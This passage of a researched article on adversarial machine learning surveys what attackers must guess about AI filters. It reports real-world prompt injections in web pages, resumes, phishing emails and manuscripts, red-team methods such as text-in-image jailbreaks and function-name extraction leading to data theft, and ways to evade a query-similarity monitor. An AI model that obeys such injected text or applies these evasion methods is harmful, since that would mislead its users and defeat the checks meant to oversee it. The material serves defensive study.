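Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6%, but that figure assumes a random sample, and they surveyed volunteers. The answers also cover only the access companies knew they were giving. Cylance's developers might well have said that outsiders couldn't access their model, even though every customer had an encrypted copy of it. Proofpoint's might have said that senders couldn't see the filter's scores. The researchers warn that the real exposure could be greater than the survey shows.

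Respondents who knew more about security, or about AI security in particular, were no more or less likely to give outsiders access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend instead on the business model or the type of application. A company that sells translations, for example, has to accept its customers' text and show them the result, even if it is worried about attackers. The survey left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, which are designed for users to enter text and read the answer.

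## What must attackers guess about systems built on language models?

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT take instructions in ordinary words. Companies use them to summarise email, sort job applications and browse the web, so the models also read text written by strangers. The company's instructions and the stranger's text reach the model together, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection, which is text placed where the model will read it and written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

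Suppose the recipient of the gift-card email has an AI assistant that summarises new mail. The sender could add a hidden sentence telling the assistant to call the offer urgent. The sender can write this sentence without knowing any features, weights or thresholds. The same words may also work on several models, so the sender may not need a stand-in model either.

The sender still has to guess a good deal about the system around the model. The sentence does nothing if the recipient has no assistant, or if the mail program strips out hidden text before the assistant sees it. It may also fail if the assistant's task is to sort mail, not summarise it. A sender who wants the assistant to forward private files must also guess that the assistant can send email and that no other software checks its messages first.

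### Counting attempts

In 2025 and 2026, several groups looked for prompt injections outside the laboratory. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known phrases and checked the matches by hand. Google searched several snapshots of the same archive. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described cases it found while monitoring the web.

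*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines resumes collected by the recruiting company hireEZ. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) looks for research papers with hidden messages to AI reviewers. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on an email campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed.

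| Source | Examined | Found | Usual aims | Success in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages | Disrupting, deterring or detecting AI visitors | Not measured |
| Google | 2–3 billion web pages per snapshot | No total given | Pranks, promotion, deterring AI visitors | None reported |
| Unit 42 | Not stated | 12 cases described | From nonsense answers to unauthorised payments | None reported |
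| Zhang and colleagues | 196,682 resumes | 2,030 flagged | A better chance of selection | Not measured |
| Lin | Unknown (keyword searches) | 18 manuscripts | A favourable review | Unknown |
| Mascellino | Not stated | One email campaign of unstated size | Getting the recipient to open the email | None reported |

These are all counts of attempts, and a hidden sentence on a web page is not proof that a model ever read it. The attempts are rare, at least on the web, where Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one page in 124,000. More than half of the phrases their search turned up were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. But the search would have missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages and any site that shows its hidden text only to AI visitors.

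### Messages to machines on the web

Most of the people who write to machines on the web don't seem to be criminals. In the Common Crawl data, the operators of the websites had placed 80.6% of the injections themselves. Khodayari and colleagues then added results from two search engines for internet servers, which brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 8,469 tried to make a model produce garbage, 4,093 tried to protect personal information or other content, and 3,096 tried to identify AI visitors. Another 1,521 promoted a product or website or demanded good reviews. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. (Some had more than one aim.)

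Attackers copy much of the wording, as they do with the blocklists in phishing kits, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. One of them, an instruction for a model to repeat a fixed text forever, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 websites and servers in the collection.

More than half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical lines that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. The people who wrote these injections were guessing that AI programs read the headers. To find out what models do with such text, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections, giving them each page in four forms.

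| What the model received | Followed the injection | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| An outline of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models followed the injection in about 1.6% of the 5,200 runs. The form that includes the headers had the lowest rate, so the most popular hiding place may be one of the least effective. Many of the errors occurred because the length of the page, not the injection, made the input too long for the model, though a site owner who wanted to disrupt AI visitors might still be happy with that.

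Small models followed 4.2% of the injections, compared with 0.6% for commercial models whose design is secret. The commercial models also pointed out the injection in a quarter of their runs. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The models could only write summaries, so the test doesn't measure the danger to AI agents, which are programs that can act on what they read.

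Website owners who inject instructions into their pages may never learn whether a model has obeyed them. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection, and nothing indicates that their owners had evidence that it worked. Some injections do provide feedback. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 traps that tell an AI visitor to contact a certain address or reveal itself in some other way. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for finding hidden prompts, describes a similar trap on a personal page. A criminal could use such a trap to find out which AI agents visit a site and obey its injected instructions before attempting anything more ambitious.

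### Guessing what an agent can do

Some of the web pages that Unit 42 describes contain instructions for AI agents to spend money. One instruction is to send $5,000 through an online payment service, and others are to make a donation, buy running shoes or subscribe to a paid plan. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler also found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. These instructions can work only on an agent that can make payments and doesn't ask its user first. The page's author can't see whether a visitor meets either condition.

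Unit 42 rates an instruction to delete a database as "critical", but its ratings reflect what the person who wrote the instruction wanted. A program can't delete a database it has no access to, even if it tries to follow the instruction.

The clearest sign of guessing is a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. The scammer made some of the text tiny or transparent, placed some outside the visible page, encoded some, translated some into other languages, and used a script to add some after a delay. Labels in the code numbered these methods as layers. Someone who knew which parts of the page the checker read and which phrases it filtered out would have needed only one or two of them.

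The extra attempts make up for not knowing the target, as the twenty workplace words did in the toy email, but they also make the page much easier for a security company to notice. Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" in a heading, but says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. Attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5% of the injections Unit 42 detected according to its text, but 5.5% according to its chart.

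The injections Google found were mostly pranks and experiments. Few tried to steal data, and few used the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a total, the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Google expects more because AI agents have become more capable, which makes them more valuable targets. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for such attacks.

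### Emails with two readers

The phishing email that Barracuda analysed was written for both a person and an AI assistant. It looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. It had a password-protected attachment, which many email scanners can't inspect, and gave the recipient the password. Hidden text in the email could make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent.

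The sender loses little by guessing wrong about the assistant. If the recipient doesn't use one, the message is still an ordinary phishing email, and the only added risk is that a filter detects the hidden text. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails more than a year earlier, but neither account gives the number of victims.

Many more phishers seem to rely on an older kind of hidden text. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) summarises another Barracuda finding, in which the hidden text was harmless and gave no instructions. This is the same idea as padding spam with innocent words, and it could fool either a filter that counts words or one that uses a language model, so the sender doesn't have to know which kind the recipient has. The million in the title is the number of emails that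 used the trick, and far fewer may have got through because of it.

### Job applicants mostly hide qualifications

Job applicants usually can't see or query the software that screens them. They may know that many employers use AI, but not which model a particular employer's software uses, what the model has to look for, or how the software extracts text from a resume.

Zhang and colleagues use "prompt injection" for any hidden text meant to influence resume screening. More than 90% of the cases they found contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. By their percentages, only about 140 of the nearly 200,000 resumes contained a hidden instruction to a model. The other hidden text is closer to mimicry, since applicants use it to make their resumes look like those of better candidates.

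Attackers can guess less about a screening system if they hide a list of skills in a resume rather than an instruction. An instruction works only if a language model reads it, whereas a list of skills can also influence a simple keyword search. Applicants were hiding such lists in 2019, before screening with language models was common. Zhang and colleagues also point out that many systems first sort a resume into fields such as skills and education. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of defences, notes that invented qualifications can be more reliable than instructions because they fit into these fields, while an instruction may not.

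*ResumeShield* also cites experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage disappeared when many did. An applicant would therefore also have to guess how many other applicants are using it.

In one of the two collections, the share of resumes with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect it fell because applicants became more afraid of being caught. All these figures are approximate. A manual check suggests that about 14% of the flagged resumes were false alarms. The researchers also found no hidden text in 100 resumes that neither detector had flagged, but the true rate among unflagged resumes could still be as high as about 3%, three times the rate they reported.

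Applicants also have to guess what kind of filter the employer uses. Zhang and colleagues tried three general detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two found only 7 and 5 of the 100, because they look for commands and most applicants don't give any. The third found 87, but more than 99% of the resumes it flagged had no hidden text. The researchers also built their own detectors, which look for text that a computer can extract but a person can't see, and hireEZ now uses them. An applicant who left out commands to avoid suspicion would get past most filters that look for commands, but could still be caught by one that looks for hidden text.

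### Simple methods in Microsoft's tests

Microsoft's security testers have had more success with simple methods than the web counts might suggest. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations since 2021, reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. The most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts of a product.

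This is a summary of experience, without success rates or a controlled comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite the study of 100 phishing pages by Apruzzese and co-authors and say that the pages evaded the detector, but the detector had only marked them as uncertain.

In one operation, the testers attacked a model that accepts both text and pictures. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when they asked in text, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on a picture. Anyone could do this with basic image software. But the testers discovered it by trying various techniques and reading the model's answers, which a scammer who hides a sentence on a web page can't do.

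Another operation depended even more on feedback. The testers used prompts in a less widely used language to make a product reveal the names of its internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to make the product write a script that ran those functions, and used the script to extract private data. They wrote all the prompts by hand, without calculating anything, but without the product's answers they would have had to guess the function names.

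Criminals try to get this kind of information too. Barracuda's examples include a fake maintenance message meant to make a customer-support chatbot reveal its configuration, and Khodayari and colleagues found nine injections that asked a model for its instructions. If a chatbot complied, attackers would have much less to guess about its task and tools.

The testers' experience also shows that an attack can fail because the model isn't capable enough to understand it. Larger models can often read base64, a standard code that turns data into letters and digits, but smaller ones may not. An attacker who encodes an instruction to get it past a filter is guessing that the model behind the filter can decode it. The scammer with the 24 hidden messages avoided having to choose by including both plain and encoded versions.

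### Practising on the reviewer's chatbot

Researchers who hide instructions in their manuscripts hope that a reviewer will give the paper to a chatbot. Lin found 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. Fifteen used a few short, nearly identical commands, and the other three shared a longer outline for a flattering review. Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin doubts this, because all the messages would have benefited the authors. A real trap could ask for something useless, such as the unrelated story requested in a manuscript that *PhantomLint* describes.

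The copied commands may not work. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues, including Apruzzese (2025), added one of them to two rejected papers and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to review each paper five times. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and every review still listed weaknesses. The test was small, and the scores had little room to rise. But in further tests, other commands from real manuscripts also had no effect or worked less well than the researchers' own.

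An author who hides commands in a paper also can't know whether a reviewer will ask the model for "strengths and weaknesses" or for every flaw in the paper. In Lin's test, hidden commands had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

An author can reduce this uncertainty without contacting the reviewer. Collu and colleagues reasoned that a reviewer in a hurry would probably use a popular, free chatbot that accepts PDF files. They asked scholars how they would request a review and derived four typical requests from the answers. They then wrote hidden instructions, added text meant to catch a model's attention, and tested the combination on ChatGPT with 26 rejected papers. The instructions generally worked, and also worked on another OpenAI model.

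The results against models from Google and Anthropic depended heavily on adding the right kind of attention-catching text for each model. An author who didn't know which model the reviewer would use could include several versions, and the attack still worked. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but an author can repeat the tests on the current ones for little or nothing. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites other controlled studies in which hidden instructions led AI reviewers to give higher scores and report fewer weaknesses. In one study that Lin cites, the average score rose from 5.34 to 7.99.

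The author is in much the same position as a malware developer with a private copy of an antivirus product. The author loses very little when a test fails, and neither the reviewer nor the conference sees the failure. Like the developer's copy, the author's test setup is incomplete, since the reviewer may use a different chatbot, phrase the request unusually or read the paper after all.

People who submit documents to a court may know even less about who or what will read them. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that an American litigant without a lawyer had hidden prompt injections in court filings and hid more after being caught. Lawyers who tested the idea found that some models noticed the hidden text and others didn't. A litigant can run the same test but still won't know whether the judge uses a model.

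Authors who submit to some conferences no longer have to guess whether a model will read their paper. Starting with its 2026 meeting, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gives every submitted paper an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. But the AI reviews contain no scores, so a hidden request for a high score would be wasted.

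## Should a defence count on the attacker not knowing how it works?

Companies usually reveal much less about their spam filters and fraud detectors than a conference that announces its AI reviews. Researchers disagree about whether such secrecy should count at all when judging a defence.

The stricter view comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers, arguing that protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance of the design. Both keys and designs can leak, but a key is much easier to replace. Researchers who apply this view to machine learning test each defence against an attacker who knows everything about it.

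Apruzzese and colleagues think defences against less informed attackers also deserve study, because companies are likely to face such attackers. They consider it unfair to reject a paper just because it assumes an attacker with imperfect knowledge.

### Secret keys and secret designs

An anonymous reviewer of their paper, whose comments they published, warned them not to confuse two kinds of defence. The reviewer thought it reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only submit queries, but unreasonable to rely on one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing.

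Suppose the toy spam filter never shows its scores and closes any account that sends ten blocked messages. Knowing both rules doesn't get a sender any more feedback. Now suppose it also blocks any email with more than fifteen workplace words. This stops the sender who pads the gift-card email with twenty, but only until the sender learns the rule and uses five.

Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the reviewer's point. They replied that ideally every defence would work against fully informed attackers, but a defence that stops a likely threat can still be useful. The fifteen-word rule might stop a lot of spam for a while, but it would be a mistake to assume that it will keep doing so.

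How long a secret lasts depends partly on how many possibilities an attacker has to try. If the limit on workplace words could sensibly be anything from 6 to 25, there are only 20 possibilities. A 128-bit encryption key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. An attacker who becomes able to make a thousand times as many attempts gains about 10 bits, which is more than enough to find the word limit but leaves 118 bits of the key to guess. Google's keyed defence for Gmail follows Kerckhoffs in relying on a secret key.

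Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers with limited knowledge can be as dangerous as fully informed ones. They cite Song and Mittal, who found a much smaller gap between the two than earlier work had estimated. But Song and Mittal studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a person's data was used to train a model. They did not measure how much a spammer gains from knowing a filter's features or threshold. If the gap were equally small for evasion, uninformed attackers would be worth studying, and a defence should not rely on their ignorance.

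Researchers can test a defence against attackers with different levels of knowledge. Barradas and colleagues did this with FlowLens, a system that classifies network traffic. Their first attackers didn't know that FlowLens existed, and failed. The researchers then gave the attackers more knowledge and abilities. Tests like this show how much of a defence's success depends on secrecy.

### What 88 papers let the attacker know

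Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 conference papers, selected from 1,549. Only 24 of the 88 focused on defences, and most of those assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge.

The reviewers asked four questions about the weakest attacker in each paper:

- Does the attacker know the model's design or its learned parameters?
- Does the attacker know what type of data the model receives, such as images or malware?
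- What output can the attacker see?
- What does the attacker know about the training data, or what power do they have over it?

They published the answers for each paper but did not look for trends, because the scenarios differed so much and the papers often described them unclearly. Counting the answers to the last two questions still gives a rough idea of what researchers assumed.

| The weakest attacker | All 88 papers | The 46 papers on evasion |
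|---|---|---|
| Sees a score or other details beyond the label | 58 | 31 |
| Sees only the model's label | 8 | 2 |
| Sees only the whole system's decision | 4 | 3 |
| Sees no output, or needs none | 18 | 10 |
| Knows nothing about the training data | 45 | 28 |

In about two-thirds of the papers, even the weakest attacker saw more than a label, whereas a spammer with a test mailbox usually learns only whether a message arrived. Attackers in the papers had much less access to training data, but in the largest experiment on Android malware, they lost more from having no feedback than from having the wrong data.

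The attacker knew the type of data in 85 of the 88 papers, which reveals the features of an image classifier but not those of a spam filter. None of the four questions is directly about features, thresholds or the other layers of a system, so the review can't show how often researchers assumed that attackers knew them.

The answers about the model itself are also hard to interpret. One "black-box" attacker, for example, didn't know the learned parameters but did know the network's architecture, training algorithm and settings. About a fifth of the papers tested real systems, and all of those were visible to their users. The research is therefore weakest on the systems that attackers have to guess most about.

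### The argument from cost

Some practitioners say they have more urgent problems than informed attackers. In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist at Sophos AI, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples weren't his team's first priority. He posted a picture that contrasted the single malware model in research papers with the many parts of a real detection system.

Battista Biggio, who co-wrote *Wild Patterns*, mostly agreed, but thought an automated search through combinations of changes to a program could find blind spots even in a complex system. Saxe's colleague Konstantin Berlin asked why Sophos should prioritise this when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection. He also bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite the tool that produced the files.

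Biggio replied that it depended, because legitimate programs also contain the kinds of changes these attacks make. He added that his group had wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others, and had never meant to beat a whole antivirus product.

Apruzzese and colleagues think both men had a point, because Berlin was talking about mass attacks and researchers often study subtle ones. Berlin gave no data to support his bet. Even if he was right, a few hours may be enough for a gang that needs its malware to run once inside one company. But his argument doesn't depend on attackers' ignorance, because analysts can respond to a wave of similar files whether or not the attacker knows they are watching.

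Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to include such costs when they describe a threat. A defender would judge how likely an attack is by comparing what it costs the attacker with what it earns. Multiplying that likelihood by the damage gives the risk, which the defender can compare with the price of a countermeasure. Of the 88 papers, 27% didn't mention costs. Those that measured them often counted queries or computing time and left out human effort.

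The answer also depends on who does the calculation. If malware gets past a detector and the customer pays a ransom, the company that sold the detector may lose little, because its contract usually protects it. The company could reasonably decide against a countermeasure that its customers would want.

### When is a robust model worth having?

Raff and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. A robust model is one trained to withstand an attacker's changes, which usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. They assume that every attack on a normal model succeeds, while a robust model makes mistakes on attacks no more often than on anything else. Suppose that:

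- *A* is the normal model's accuracy
- *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks
- *k* is the cost of missing an attack, divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake

Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if it loses less accuracy than

*A* × *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this is *A* × *p*. If a company's normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the company should then accept a robust model only if that model is at least 94.05% accurate. The table applies the formula to other cases.

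| Cost of missing an attack | Lowest acceptable accuracy if 1% of inputs are attacks | Lowest acceptable accuracy if 0.01% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary mistake | 94.05% | 94.99% |
| 10 times as much | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| 100 times as much | 47.3% | 94.1% |

The result depends heavily on two numbers that a company may not know. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of inputs to put an upper limit on the share that are attacks. If 300 checks find none, the company can be about 95% confident that the share is below 1%. To show it is below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 checks, and its staff would have to be able to recognise an attack.

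Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies, partly because training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. In their own judgement, evasion by a fully informed attacker is "impractical", with a probability close to zero, but evasion by less informed attackers is "realistic". They reason that an attacker with access to a hospital's model and data could change a diagnosis more easily by editing the patient's record than by altering a scan.

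That is convincing for a model kept inside a hospital, but not for one that a company sells to the public, as Cylance did. Raff and colleagues accept this exception and name others, including governments, banks and companies that supply models to many customers. They also expect the risk to grow as companies close easier routes, until attacking the model takes the least effort.

They find some reassurance in an earlier experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for fully informed attackers. But the spammer in the earlier example could break even with a success rate of 4%.

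### How easily can a defender see the guessing?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, look at what an attacker would have to do before an attack could start. They give the example of a published attack on a system that detects hospital staff who look at patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who requests one forbidden record and hides that request among others. The attack assumes this person has full knowledge of the detection model, which doctors and nurses would normally have no reason to see.

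With the complete log of a week's requests, the attacker hid the forbidden request 77% of the time. With 30% of the log, the attacker still hid it 70% of the time, but the share of covering requests that escaped notice fell from 100% to 25%. Even 30% of the log is almost 25,000 requests, while Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 in a week.

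They also examined four cases from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and found that the attackers had obtained leaked information or could query the system freely. In the only case that was a crime, two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to fool the face recognition in a government tax system, feeding the images in through a modified phone. The tax system apparently let them try as often as they liked. Raff and colleagues put the proceeds at $77 million.

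Two of the other cases involved leaks. Proofpoint's filter exposed its scores, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI left source code and passwords on a badly configured server. Eykholt and colleagues regard such leaks as ordinary security failures that a company should fix. But such failures are why Kerckhoffs' followers assume that secrets get out.

Eykholt and colleagues prefer to catch attackers while they are still testing. They ran a query-based attack 100 times on an image classifier trained to resist such attacks. It succeeded every time, after about 72 queries on average. The queries were nearly identical, so the researchers added a monitor that stored the last 50 and raised an alarm when a new one was too similar. With the monitor in place, the attack succeeded 13 times out of 100.

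An attacker who suspects that such a monitor exists can send unrelated pictures between the test images until the earlier test images drop out of the monitor's memory. With 35 rounds of unrelated pictures between test images, the attack succeeded 23 times out of 100, and with more rounds it almost always succeeded. The attacker has to guess how long the memory is, but guessing too high only requires extra queries, while guessing too low gets the attack detected. A company could make the memory so long that its length no longer needs to be secret.

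The monitor would also have to compare queries from different accounts, since an attacker could open many. Eykholt and colleagues tried it on 132,467 ordinary pictures and voice recordings and got no false alarms. But these samples came from standard research collections, and real customers may submit the same photo twice or several shots of the same scene.

Some defences rely on the assumption that an attacker must probe the target before evading it. Attacks prepared on a stand-in model or an installed copy don't fit this assumption, and neither do the speech and driver-assistance attacks that worked without querying the target. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could send only harmless queries, use the answers to train a stand-in, and prepare the attack on it in private.

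Eykholt and colleagues blame the shortage of research on defences on excessive suspicion among reviewers. In 2023 two major security conferences accepted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defences against them. But reviewers have some reason to be suspicious, because Athalye and colleagues had shown that many earlier defences only hid a model's gradients, and that attackers could easily get round this. Eykholt and colleagues describe two rejected defences but take no position on whether either worked, so their examples don't show that reviewers turned away anything useful.

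### What AI agents make cheaper

Berlin's argument depends on the cost of building a tool that produces varied attacks, which AI may already have lowered. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware. The figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and doesn't show whether the malware got past any detector.

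*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Criminals were using software meant for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, which made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

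The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point on 3 November, saying that the danger comes from the scale at which attackers can now exploit old vulnerabilities (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Capable AI systems also use simple methods when those work. Over the summer of 2026, models from several leading companies got into real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

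These reports are mainly about breaking into computers through known weaknesses, which is different from getting a malicious file or email past a detector. The NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2027 skilled attackers will use AI automation to help them evade detection, for example by changing their malware rapidly, though it expects people to remain involved. None of the figures above comes from a direct test, which would set the same agents against one deployed detector, with and without knowledge of its design, and with and without access to its answers.

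In the earlier tests on Android malware, an attacker that made random changes and got up to 20 yes-or-no answers did better than a trained attacker that got none. This is indirect evidence that if agents make repeated attempts easy, persistence could make up for a lack of skill, at least against systems that give such answers. Agents could also speed up the reverse-engineering of products like Cylance's.

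Agents can't work out from general expertise whether an invisible system flagged a particular page. A phisher could use them to produce a thousand different pages instead of ten, but would still have to find out which ones weren't flagged. Agents might help with that by opening accounts or watching blocklists, but a company can limit this feedback or make it harder to get.

The cost of new accounts matters more as skilled work becomes cheaper. Suppose each attempt on a platform has a 5% chance of success and costs an attacker 100 dollars in skilled work and 10 dollars for a new account. The attacker needs 20 attempts on average, at a total of 2,200 dollars. If an agent does the skilled work for one dollar per attempt, the total falls to 220 dollars, of which 200 is for accounts.

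| Cost of a new account | Average cost of a success with skilled work at $100 | Average cost of a success with an agent at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2,200 | $220 |
| $20 | $2,400 | $420 |

Doubling the price of an account adds 9% to the first attacker's costs but 91% to the second's. The platform doesn't have to hide this measure, because an attacker who knows about it still has to pay for the accounts.
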